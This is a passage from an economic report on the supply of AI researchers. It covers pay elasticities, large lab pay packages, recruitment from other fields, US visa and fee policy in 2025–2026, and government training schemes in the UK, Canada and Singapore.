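Most later studies find that money brings in more people than Romer feared. Wolff and Reinthaler (2008), in *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*, found that subsidies for business research in a group of mostly rich countries raised spending about 20% more than they raised employment. If the whole difference was higher pay, the elasticity was about 5. Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied a Dutch scheme that covers part of researchers' wages. A 10% increase in the share covered raised wages by about 2%, so some of the subsidy went into pay, but probably not most of it.

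Patents are a useful check because, unlike spending, they don't go up just because salaries do. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviews studies of patents and productivity as well as spending, and finds strong evidence that public support is effective.

By contrast, *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) found that when the value of a technical field's patents rose by 1%, the amount of inventors' work going into the field rose by only 0.14%. The study used American patent applications from 1970 to 2019, covering more than seven million inventors in 132 fields, and estimated the value of patents from how companies' share prices moved when the patents came out. Inventors' response fell from 0.17% before 1996 to 0.07% afterwards, perhaps because research had become more specialised. It was somewhat larger over ten-year periods, between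 0.12% and 0.3%.

The response to pay is probably larger than these numbers, because an inventor gets only part of a patent's value. If patents became 10% more valuable and inventors' pay rose by 2%, a 1.4% increase in the number of inventors would mean an elasticity of 0.7 with respect to pay, compared with 0.14 with respect to patent value. The study also measures movement between narrow fields, and people seem more willing to enter research in general than to make such moves. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues show that the share of Americans in research occupations, which they define broadly enough to include most computing jobs, grew after 2001. These jobs paid about 14% more on average than other graduate jobs, and the gap rose only slowly, as it would if plenty of people were able to enter.

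American petroleum engineers show how fast a workforce can grow when a bachelor's degree is enough. In a household survey, their pay rose by just under 25% between 2003 and 2013 and their number by 58%, which gives an elasticity of 2.4. A survey of employers gives 5.7. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* (Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn, 2018) reports these figures and shows that the annual number of petroleum engineering degrees more than quintupled between 2003 and 2015. About 95% of the 2014 graduates found jobs in oil and gas, but after oil prices fell, only two thirds of the 2015 graduates did. Lynn and colleagues warn that the estimates are imprecise and that rapid growth is easier for a small occupation than for a large one.

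Much of the long-run response to higher pay comes from students, and Ryoo and Rosen found engineering enrolment "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects. The number of doctorates probably responds more slowly, because students have to guess what the work will pay many years ahead. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* makes this point and adds that employers who can't find enough good people may lower their standards, in which case headcount would overstate how much research capacity the higher pay has bought.

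Nobody seems to have published an elasticity for AI researchers. Research engineers resemble petroleum engineers in some ways, since a good programmer can join without a doctorate. People who lead research are more like the specialised inventors. A reasonable guess for the elasticity is 0.2 to 0.5 over the first two years and 1 to 2 over a decade. At those elasticities, employers who doubled their total spending on researchers' pay would have 12% to 26% more researchers after two years and 41% to 59% more after ten.

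### What do the largest pay offers show?

Meta made the best-known offers in the summer of 2025, when it was trying to catch up with other labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. By comparison, the median pay of the heads of large American companies was $17.1 million (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus.

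Fortune (2025) put Meta's largest individual pay packages at up to $300 million over four years, and that of Ruoming Pang, who came from Apple, at about $200 million. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had dropped out of the University of Washington, got $250 million over four years, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion if he had earned the highest bonuses and Meta's shares had done very well. He joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed sum and left in September 2026, according to 金融界's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Most of these figures come from unnamed sources, and Meta has disputed some of them.

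Meta's offers did little to enlarge the field. Of the first 50 or so recruits, at least 21 came from OpenAI and more than a dozen from Google, according to Asianet Newsable. The offers didn't enlarge Meta's own research staff for long either. The company hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, while Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%. The Chinese commentary *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) cites these figures from the data provider People in AI. Without the high pay, Meta might have lost even more people.

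Such pay makes sense if a few people have experience that others can't get quickly. The four largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026. A researcher on $75 million a year costs about a hundredth of one percent of that, and might save more than their pay by preventing one failed training run. Employers may also pay to keep someone away from a competitor. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues call this defensive hiring, and in their model it works best when the supply of researchers is inelastic.

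In the short run, higher pay hardly increases the number of people with experience training frontier models, because only a few companies train them. A Chinese headhunter told the technology outlet 36Kr that about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining run (the first and broadest stage of training a model), according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. But a price of $75 million for one person is almost no evidence of how hard it is to find a competent researcher at $500,000.

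Ordinary researchers' pay is better evidence about the whole field. In the same report, an employee of a large Chinese technology company said that an ordinary AI researcher now expected at least 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000), twice as much as a year earlier. Doctoral interns in the most sought-after teams earned 5,000 yuan or more a day, so they made about as much in two days as interns had made in a month two years before. If the elasticity over one year were 2 and nothing else had changed, doubling pay would have quadrupled the number of researchers, and it is hard to believe that it did. The shortage in China therefore seems to extend well beyond star researchers, although the figures come from a few insiders at companies that were competing hard for staff.

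American labs also pay far more than they used to. The highest packages in the field were around $500,000 in 2017, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. By early 2026, OpenAI had paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. These bonuses go to existing employees, so they show that experienced staff are scarce.

Higher pay would currently do little to increase the number of beginners who become researchers, because fellowships turn most applicants away and labs have few research openings. When an employer already has more suitable applicants than jobs, offering more money attracts more or better applicants but doesn't add researchers. The elasticities in this section apply to a market in which employers hire every suitable person who will accept the going rate, which is truer of experienced researchers than of beginners.

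Pay probably matters most for people who are already successful in other jobs, such as senior software engineers and quantitative analysts in finance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned staff that more and more recruits come for the money rather than the mission, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). This suggests that money attracts people.

### How many people could switch from other fields?

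There seems to be no published count of how many physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or financial analysts become AI researchers, or of how much research they then produce. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) tracks authors who begin to publish mainly on AI, but only those who come from two other areas of computer science, systems and theory.

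Retraining can be quick for people with the right background, as OpenAI's six-month residency suggests, though labs choose these recruits carefully. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also cite earlier work that found scientists are reluctant to change research direction, even for more funding.

Young scientists seem the most likely to change fields. *Taking census of physics* (2019) found that physicists who switched to nuclear, particle or condensed matter physics typically did so by the third or fourth year of their careers. The switches that came latest in a career, including those into interdisciplinary physics, happened after about six or seven years. Moving to AI is a bigger change than switching fields within physics, though mathematics and programming skills carry over.

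The pool is large compared with the number of researchers the field takes in. Congressional Research Service figures imply that about 6.9 million Americans worked in science and engineering in 2016, mostly in computing. The table gives guesses at the share of each group that could do AI research and would switch for the right job.

| Occupation | American workers, 2016 | Guess at the share who could and would switch | People |
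|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4.0 million | 1% | 40,000 |
| Engineering | 1.6 million | 0.5% | 8,000 |
| Life sciences, including neuroscience | 280,000 | 1% | 3,000 |
| Physical sciences | 260,000 | 5% | 13,000 |
| Mathematical occupations | 170,000 | 10% | 17,000 |
| Total | | | about 80,000 |

The shares are guesses, and the true total could easily be half or twice as large. Some of the computing workers already do AI research, and quantitative analysts are hard to place because official statistics spread them across several occupations. Even so, the total is 50 to 100 times the number of people who enter AI research in the United States each year with an AI doctorate or no doctorate, estimated earlier at 800 to 1,700. Half of the total comes from computing, even though programmers are assumed to be only a tenth as likely as mathematicians to be able and willing to switch.

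*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) identified about 1.5 million scientists worldwide who had published for at least five years in a row. Many of them now have a reason to stay in their own fields, since a physicist, for example, can work with AI without leaving physics. Among scientists who had published for at least ten years in a row, those who used AI in their own subjects published 2.4 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, though this may be because better scientists took up AI sooner.

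Most people in the pool could already earn more in AI, though many finance analysts earn as much as AI researchers do. The average American scientist or engineer made $94,450 in 2016, whereas OpenAI's residency pays at a rate of $220,000 a year. The gap is large even after allowing for a decade of pay rises elsewhere. Most of those who could earn more probably stay where they are because labs don't offer them jobs or because they prefer their present work. Higher pay wouldn't lead labs to offer more jobs.

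Job losses in other fields may bring some people into AI research whom higher pay hasn't attracted. The Progressive Policy Institute reported in 2026 that American scientific research jobs had fallen by about 20,000 in a year. In the 1990s, physicists who couldn't find work in physics similarly moved into finance.

### What do the other fields lose?

The effect on other fields depends on where the people moving into AI come from. If 17,000 people left mathematical occupations for AI, those occupations would lose a tenth of their workforce, but the same number is only 0.4% of computing workers. Many of the people who switch may not have been doing research. *The Effects of Scientists and Engineers on Productivity and Earnings* found that most scientists and engineers in American industry work in producing goods or services rather than in research and development. When one of them moves into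 AI research, the total number of researchers rises, but there is one fewer person doing work such as keeping a factory or a payment system running.

AI companies are hiring professors who train new researchers. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have hired more than 80 professors from American universities in the past few years, in subjects including computer science, mathematics, physics and philosophy, according to a count by The Atlantic cited in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026). If each had supervised 0.45 doctorates a year, the median rate in computing, universities would lose about 36 doctorates a year until they found replacements, compared with the nearly 3,000 that American universities award annually in computing alone.

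The average may understate the harm, because companies don't hire professors at random. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) followed about 60,700 AI researchers and found that 8% had moved from universities to industry. Papers by industry researchers received about twice as many citations as papers by academics, which may mean that companies hire established and rising stars. A university can usually replace a professor who leaves, but the students may get a less able supervisor.

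Fields that keep their people may still have to pay more for them. A physics department that competes with AI labs is in a similar position to the computer manufacturers Goolsbee describes, which had to match the pay of defence contractors. If the department raises pay on a fixed budget, it can employ fewer physicists, even if nobody leaves for AI.

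## How far does immigration policy limit the supply of AI researchers?

American immigration policy has a much larger effect on the number of AI researchers in the United States than on the number in the world. About two thirds of new computer science doctoral students at North American universities come from abroad, and most foreign graduates of American universities stay. The restrictions of 2025 and 2026 could mean that fewer come and fewer stay. But many of the people the United States turns away will do research elsewhere, and frontier labs can afford visa fees that would stop a university or a small company from hiring foreign researchers.

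### How much does the United States depend on foreign students?

In the Taulbee Survey 2025, international applicants sent 77% of the applications for computing doctorates (36,450 of 47,267). Departments made offers on about 12% of these and on 16% of domestic applications, so international applicants received 71% of offers.

The Computing Research Association also reports how many of the students who enrol and graduate are nonresidents (students on temporary visas). Departments don't know the status of every student, so the table gives three figures for the nonresident share. The lowest counts students of unknown status as residents, the middle one leaves them out, and the highest counts them as nonresidents.

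| Computer science doctorates, 2025 | Nonresident | Resident | Unknown | Lowest share | Share of known | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New students | 1,798 | 780 | 225 | 64% | 70% | 72% |
| All students | 9,714 | 4,930 | 2,345 | 57% | 66% | 71% |
| Graduates | 962 | 537 | 410 | 50% | 64% | 72% |

Missing data explains most of the gap between nonresidents' reported share of new students (64%) and of graduates (50%), so the gap is weak evidence that many foreign students drop out. Departments didn't know the status of 8% of new students and 21% of graduates. Among people of known status, nonresidents make up 70% of new students and 64% of graduates. The survey's commentary also puts residents of known ethnicity at 41% of graduates, but its table lists only 537 of them, or 28%.

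Among graduates of American computing PhD programs whose departments knew where they went, 93% took their first job in the United States. This figure includes Americans, who seldom leave. If everyone who left was foreign, and foreign students were 64% of graduates, then about 89% of foreign graduates stayed. But departments had lost track of 621 graduates, 30% of the total, and those who moved abroad are probably harder to trace. If half of those 621 also left the country, only about 69% of foreign graduates stayed.

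Longer-run figures fall between these two. *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) found that about 77% of foreigners who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the United States in early 2017. The share was 90% for Chinese graduates and 87% for Indian graduates. When these graduates decided whether to stay, older immigration rules applied and China had fewer good research jobs.

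### From student visa to green card

A foreign student first needs an F-1 visa. US law doesn't limit how many are issued each year, but applicants must have a home abroad and intend to come temporarily, only to study (Department of Homeland Security, *Optional Practical Training Fees*, 2026). An applicant who says they plan a career at an American lab therefore risks refusal.

After graduating, a foreign student can work for a year under Optional Practical Training (OPT) if a school official recommends it and the immigration service approves. Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) can apply for two more years, according to *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026). OPT has no numerical limit. About 67% of foreign PhD graduates use it, according to *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026), an analysis by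 the Institute for Progress, a think tank that opposes the new fees.

To stay longer, most graduates need an H-1B, a skilled-worker visa that an employer applies for and that normally lasts up to six years. This is the first step where the number of places is capped. The United States issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, as PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026) reports. Employers ask for far more, so the government holds a lottery. New employees at frontier labs usually need to win it, but universities and many nonprofit and government research organisations are exempt from the cap.

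The main alternative is the O-1 visa, which has no cap or lottery and is for people of "extraordinary ability". Many established AI researchers have evidence that can help them qualify, such as influential publications, experience reviewing other people's work, and high pay. New graduates with few papers and engineers whose best work is confidential have weaker cases.

The last step is permanent residence, or a green card. Congress allows about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, and spouses and children count towards the total. People born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of them. Indians therefore wait many years longer than Danes with the same job and qualifications. Indian applicants can usually extend their H-1B while they wait, so the country cap doesn't immediately remove them from the workforce, but it makes changing jobs or starting a company harder.

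### What changed in 2025 and 2026?

The best-known change is the $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions that President Trump announced in September 2025. It applied to workers hired outside the United States, according to Bloomberg News' *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority* (2026), so it largely spared foreign students already in the country. In June 2026 federal judge Leo Sorokin struck it down in a case brought by 20 states, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* reports. Sorokin ruled that it was a tax Congress hadn't authorised. The White House promised to appeal and pointed to a similar order that had survived in court, according to IANS's *White House Vows to Appeal Ruling Striking Down $100K H-1B Fee* (2026).

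In July an appeals court refused to suspend Sorokin's ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Trump nevertheless extended the fee in September, until 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*). The courts were still blocking the fee when he extended it.

A second fee, which DHS proposed in August 2026, would matter more for AI. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the cap, including those for graduates of American universities. Spread over a three-year first visa, that is about $34,000 a year, which would add 7% to the cost of a researcher paid $500,000 and 29% to the cost of an engineer paid $120,000.

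DHS expects to collect $8.8 billion a year in fees from 85,000 petitions, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026). This estimate assumes that employers would still fill every place. If they did, the fee wouldn't reduce the number of H-1B workers, but it would shift places towards employers who could pay. Frontier labs might find visas easier to get. Start-ups would suffer more, and universities would remain exempt.

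#### A lottery that favours high pay

The government has also changed how it chooses among applicants. Under a rule that took effect in February 2026, an applicant at the lowest of four wage levels for their occupation and area gets one entry in the lottery, and better-paid applicants get up to four. When DHS proposed the rule in 2025, it estimated the chances of winning a single draw. A graduate with three years of OPT can usually enter three draws, so if the chance of winning each one is p, the chance of winning at least once is 1 − (1 − p)³.

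| Wage level | Entries | Chance in one draw | Chance over three draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1 | 15% | 39% |
| 2 | 2 | 31% | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 46% | 84% |
| 4 (highest) | 4 | 61% | 94% |

Under the old rules, everyone had about a 30% chance of selection in one draw and 65% over three. The new lottery is therefore better for most researchers at frontier labs, whose pay would normally put them at the highest wage level, and worse for beginners at ordinary companies. Actual chances in 2026 may have been better than those in the table, because registrations by large IT outsourcing firms, which used to submit a great many, reportedly fell by 92% (PTI, *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year*).

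#### Fees for working after graduation

In October 2026 DHS proposed charging $70,000 for a first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one, so the fees for a STEM graduate who used all three years would total $100,000. Neither this fee nor the $103,265 one takes effect unless DHS issues a final rule. In mid-November, when the OPT fee was still a proposal, Alonso (2026) reported in *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* that dozens of colleges had objected, saying that they couldn't afford it and that passing the cost on to students would limit OPT to the rich.

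For AI, this may be the most damaging of the proposals. A graduate who couldn't use the two extra years would have one draw in the H-1B lottery instead of three, and at wage level 2 the chance of staying would fall from 67% to 31%. A lab might be willing to repay the $100,000 for someone it had already decided to hire. A small company, or a graduate who wanted to spend a year on independent research, probably couldn't afford it.

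Estimates of the effect vary widely. The Institute for Progress applied a published estimate of how OPT participation responds to cost and found that it would fall by between 23% and 99%. In its own survey, students were 40% to 80% less likely to try to stay under fees like these, though people often overstate how they would react to a policy they dislike. American universities award roughly 500 to 900 AI doctorates a year. If 64% go to nonresidents, 67% of those nonresidents use OPT, and the survey is right and applies to AI, between 90 and 310 new AI PhDs a year would have to leave or find another way to stay.

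#### Harder entry for students

The government has restricted student visas too. It stopped scheduling new visa interviews for about three weeks in May and June 2025, then began to examine applicants' social media accounts. A travel ban in June barred most new students from Iran and some other countries, and the government extended it to more countries from January 2026, but not to China or India. In August 2025 DHS proposed admitting students for fixed periods of up to four years instead of for as long as their course lasts. The median computing doctorate takes 5.7 years, so most computing doctoral students would need at least one extension.

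The number of new international students at American colleges fell 17% in autumn 2025, according to the Institute of International Education's *Fall 2025 International Student Enrollment Snapshot*. Doctoral programmes probably lost fewer, because they pay their students and can choose from many applicants. In a fixed group of departments, international doctoral applications rose 88% between 2022 and 2025, from 15,469 to 29,071, according to the Computing Research Association. But most of the 2025 applicants applied before the new restrictions, so the increase doesn't measure how many people the restrictions deterred. Master's programmes are more exposed, because at some computer science departments more than half of the new students come from abroad, according to the same association.

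### What do visa lotteries show about companies?

Companies that hire many foreign workers tend to be growing anyway, so comparing them with other companies is a poor way to measure the effect of visas. The H-1B lottery decides at random which applicants get a visa, so economists can avoid this problem by comparing companies that won with companies that lost.

Doran, Gelber and Isen (2022), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, used tax and patent records to study the visa lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007. Winning an extra visa had no significant effect on how many patents a company obtained. It raised total employment by less than one worker, if at all, so the company must have employed fewer other workers than it otherwise would have. They also found some evidence that profits rose and average pay fell.

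Other lottery studies had more favourable results. *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner, 2022) looked only at start-ups. Those that won a larger share of the visas they applied for were more likely to raise money and to be sold successfully or listed on the stock market, and they obtained more patents. *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2024) used census records to study the larger lottery of 2007. Winning companies grew and were more likely to survive, and on the whole they didn't employ fewer American graduates.

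Differences between the samples probably explain much of the disagreement. The two early lotteries covered only petitions that arrived as the last visas were running out, whereas the 2007 lottery covered most companies that wanted a visa. One missing engineer also matters more to a company of ten people than to one of ten thousand. In the mid-2000s, most H-1B workers were ordinary programmers or consultants, whom a company could often replace. A lab that loses someone with rare experience of training large models is more like a start-up that loses an engineer than like the average company in Doran and colleagues' data.

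All three studies compare companies with each other, so they leave out effects on the rest of the economy. If a company that loses the lottery hires an American away from a competitor, its results may hardly change, even though the country has one fewer skilled worker.

#### When companies move the work abroad

In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Britta Glennon (2024) found that multinational companies that relied on visas hired more people at their foreign offices when they couldn't get them, especially in China, India and Canada. Glennon compared companies that had relied heavily on H-1B workers with companies that hadn't, before and after the H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, and also used the later visa lotteries. For each visa they failed to get, multinationals added about 0.4 jobs abroad, and the most international ones added about 0.9.

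These jobs may not have gone to the people who missed out on visas, but the result still suggests that restrictions move a good deal of skilled work abroad rather than eliminating it. Frontier labs are well placed to move work abroad too, since several already have research offices in London or Zurich.

Changes to the H-1B cap also affect invention. *The Supply Side of Innovation* (Kerr and Lincoln, 2010) compared American cities that depended more and less heavily on H-1B workers as the cap rose and fell. When admissions were higher, inventors with Indian and Chinese names patented more in the cities that depended more on H-1B workers, and other inventors patented no less. The newcomers therefore probably did not simply replace American inventors, though names are a crude guide to who is an immigrant.

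### The case for restriction

The government argues that OPT has become a source of cheap foreign labour and that some schools and employers abuse it. Investigators found more than 10,000 participants working for "highly suspect employers", some of which listed private homes as the workplace of hundreds of students. The Institute for Progress replies that this is about 3% of participants, and that DHS could bar suspect employers directly. This is a good answer to the concern about fraud, but DHS also wants schools to recommend fewer and more promising students. A fee would achieve this only if schools or employers could identify promising students early, and if the most promising graduates went to employers who could pay.

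AI researchers are hard to describe as cheap labour, given what labs pay them. The description fits some junior programming jobs better, and Doran and colleagues' findings on crowding out and pay offer it some support.

The evidence of displacement is stronger in academic research. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about a third of them settled in the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compared American mathematicians whose specialities overlapped with Soviet ones to those whose specialities didn't. The first group began to publish less and were more likely to move to lower-ranked universities. The number of mathematics posts hardly grew, so newcomers often took posts that would otherwise have gone to Americans.

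Jewish chemists who fled Nazi Germany had the opposite effect. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) found that American patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, mainly because new American inventors entered them. The chemical industry was growing and could employ these people, as the AI industry can now. Displacement is therefore unlikely to be a serious problem for experienced AI researchers, whom labs are competing to hire. It is more plausible for beginners, because labs have few openings for them.

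Doctoral places are also limited, so foreign students probably take some that Americans would otherwise get. If the number of new nonresident students in computer science fell by 30%, departments would lose about 540 students, or 19% of their intake. To replace them all, they would have to admit 69% more residents. They would have enough applicants, since they turned down 84% of domestic applications across all computing fields in 2025. But they would be admitting people they had ranked below the foreign students, and some of the best would already have accepted places elsewhere. If they replaced only half of the lost students, their intake would fall by about 10%, and most of the effect on the number of doctorates awarded would come after 2030.

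Another argument for restricting immigration is that foreign researchers can take knowledge home, and sometimes steal it. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google employee, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Such theft is a reason to control access to secrets and vet people in sensitive jobs. A general fee would be a poor safeguard, because a foreign government could easily pay it for a spy, while most honest students couldn't.

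Security policy can also drive away people who would otherwise have come or stayed. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) finds that as US-China tension grew from 2016 to 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme. Those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Both groups became more likely to go to another English-speaking country.

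### Where do the others go?

Governments outside the United States are trying to recruit skilled workers and researchers from abroad. When Canada offered work permits to 10,000 holders of American H-1B visas in July 2023, applicants filled the quota within two days. Canada's November 2025 budget set aside C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad. The European Union announced €500 million for 2025 to 2027 for its Choose Europe for Science initiative, and Britain created a £54 million fund to bring in leading researchers and their teams.

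These schemes are too small to replace American universities. They cover all of science, and Canada's would spend up to C$1.7 million per researcher. At the same amount per person, the European money would pay for very roughly 500 people, compared with the 9,714 nonresidents studying for computer science doctorates in the Taulbee Survey. The schemes also mostly target established researchers, whereas the American system's strength is admitting and training students. Ordinary doctoral places in Canada and Europe probably matter more than the recruitment funds.

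China introduced its K visa in October 2025 for young foreigners with a background in science and technology. Applicants don't need an invitation from a Chinese employer, so they can look for work after they arrive, which the H-1B doesn't allow. But the K visa gives no right to permanent residence, and few foreigners speak enough Chinese to work easily in a Chinese company. China is likely to gain far more from Chinese researchers who return or never leave.

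Most leading Chinese AI researchers in the United States have stayed so far. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions six years later. Students may respond more strongly to new restrictions, because leading researchers have usually sorted out their visas already.

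More Chinese researchers are also building their whole careers at home. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examined about 200 people who wrote papers for the Chinese lab DeepSeek. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. American visa rules don't directly affect people who never wanted to leave China, and those people still count toward the world's supply of researchers.

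#### Is a researcher as productive elsewhere?

Moving to the United States seems to make researchers more productive, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, followed medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Those who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who moved to other countries, even after accounting for their Olympiad scores. Some of that gap must come from selection, because American universities choose people on much more than an Olympiad score, and the most ambitious people may be the most eager to move there.

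In *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, Kahn and MacGarvie (2016) compared foreign students whose Fulbright scholarships required them to leave the United States after their doctorate with similar students who were free to stay. Leaving reduced the research output of people from poor countries but had little effect on people from rich ones. This suggests that the effect of leaving depends on whether the other country has good laboratories and colleagues.

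Shi, Liu and Wang (2023) found that young scientists who returned to China under a government scheme went on to publish more as lead scientists than similar people who stayed abroad, largely because they had more money and bigger teams (*Has China's Young Thousand Talents Program Been Successful in Recruiting and Nurturing Top-Caliber Scientists?*). AI researchers who return may also have bigger teams, but they may have fewer advanced chips because the United States restricts exports of these chips to China.

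An invented example shows how the effects combine. Suppose a rule keeps 1,000 future AI researchers out of the United States. Of these, 700 do AI research elsewhere, where they are 70% as productive as they would have been in America, and the other 300 take up different work. Americans who would otherwise have chosen other careers fill 200 of the vacancies and are just as productive as the people they replace. The United States then has 800 fewer AI researchers, and the world has 100 fewer. World research output falls by the work of 310 US-based researchers (1,000 − 490 − 200), about three times the fall in the number of researchers worldwide.

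The loss of researchers is probably smallest among the people labs want most, who can get an O-1 visa or work for the same company in London with access to the same chips. It is larger among students from poor countries who can't get a visa for a doctorate and have no comparable place to study at home. Those students would not have joined a lab until the early 2030s, so most of the loss from today's restrictions would take years to show up in the number of researchers.

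## Can governments train more AI researchers?

Governments can train more AI researchers, but outside China the numbers are small and the results come slowly. The UK's doctoral centres in AI take about 200 students a year, and the first students of the current wave will graduate in 2028. Evaluations of these programmes mostly count participants, so it is also unclear how many would have entered the field anyway.

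### Most government AI training is not for researchers

Most people whom governments train in AI learn to use it, not to improve it. Canada's three national AI institutes taught 37,000 to 47,000 people a year from 2022 to 2025, mainly through online courses, workshops and bootcamps, according to the *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) by ISED, the Canadian industry ministry. In 2023–24, professors who hold the government's AI research chairs supervised 310 graduates, while the institutes taught about 150 times as many people.

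The gap will probably widen. Canada now wants to bring basic AI lessons to a million students and train more than 3,000 educators, according to its innovation department's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. In Singapore, the digital ministry's *National AI Impact Programme* teaches accountants to automate financial reports and lawyers to use AI for research and contracts. These courses may well help the economy, but they hardly affect the number of researchers.

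### Four programmes outside China

The table draws on Times Higher Education, ISED (2022), Mellors-Bourne (2024) and MDDI (2026). The costs per person are simple divisions.

| Programme | Start | Budget | People | Cost per person | Time to first graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK doctoral centres in AI, first wave | 2019 | £201 million, about half from the government | 1,000 students over five years | £201,000 | about four years |
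| Canada's AI chairs, first phase | 2017 | C$86.5 million | 105 professors by March 2021 | C$824,000 | depends on their students' degrees |
| English conversion courses, first phase | 2020 | £13.5 million | more than 7,600 master's students | £1,800, plus fees that students pay | about one year |
| Singapore's AI apprenticeship | 2018 | part of US$50 million announced in 2022 | more than 400 by February 2026 | unknown | nine months |

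#### The UK's doctoral centres

A centre for doctoral training admits a group of students each year, teaches them together, and gives each one a supervisor. Companies such as Google and Amazon contributed £78 million to the first 16 AI centres, and universities contributed £23 million. One of these centres, ART-AI, reports that its graduates work in both industry and academia.

In October 2023 the UK government put £117 million into 12 new doctoral training centres, according to the science ministry (DSIT, 2024). UKRI, the national research funder, planned to admit a new group of students to four-year doctorates each year for five years, starting in 2024–25, so the last group will finish in about 2032.

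Governments can spend more on doctoral training and still train fewer students. Chemistry World's *Doctoral training receives £1 billion but student numbers to fall by 5%* reports that total funding for doctoral centres across engineering and the physical sciences rose from £944 million to £1.09 billion between two funding rounds, while the number of students fell. The cost per student rose by about 22% before adjusting for inflation. If the AI centres' cost per student rose as much, £117 million of public money would pay for about 960 students, slightly fewer than £100 million did in the first wave.

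#### Canada's chairs

Canada funds professors through five-year chairs, and those professors then train students. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs the programme. ISED, the federal innovation department, found that at one of the programme's three institutes, 42% of the money went to graduate students and 40% to raising the chairholders' own pay.

Institute members supervised 504 students and postdocs in 2017–18 and 1,431 in 2020–21. This increase probably overstates how much training expanded, because when a professor already working in Canada joined an institute, their existing students were added to the count. Of the 105 chairholders in March 2021, the programme had kept 50 in Canada and recruited the other 55.

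By 2023–24 there were 129 chairs, and they supervised 310 graduates, almost twice the target of 160. That is about 2.4 graduates per chair, though some probably had master's degrees. The government now plans to increase the number of chairs from 143 to nearly 200, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. At the same rate, 57 more chairs would supervise about 140 more graduates a year. If half of the new chairholders already teach in Canada, as in the first phase, the true increase may be closer to 70.

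Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers still fell from 10% in 2019 to 3% in 2022, according to a Paulson Institute count that ISED cites. ISED attributes the decline to faster expansion in other countries. The share might have fallen further without the chairs, so the decline isn't good evidence that the programme failed.

#### Conversion courses and apprenticeships

England's conversion courses teach AI or data science to people whose first degree was usually in something else. Universities designed more than 30 new courses, and all but a few admitted their first students within a year of receiving funding. They aimed for 2,500 students and enrolled three times as many. But Mellors-Bourne found that the share of students from the UK fell from 56% in the first year to 14% in the third. Much of the growth therefore depended on foreign students being able to get visas.

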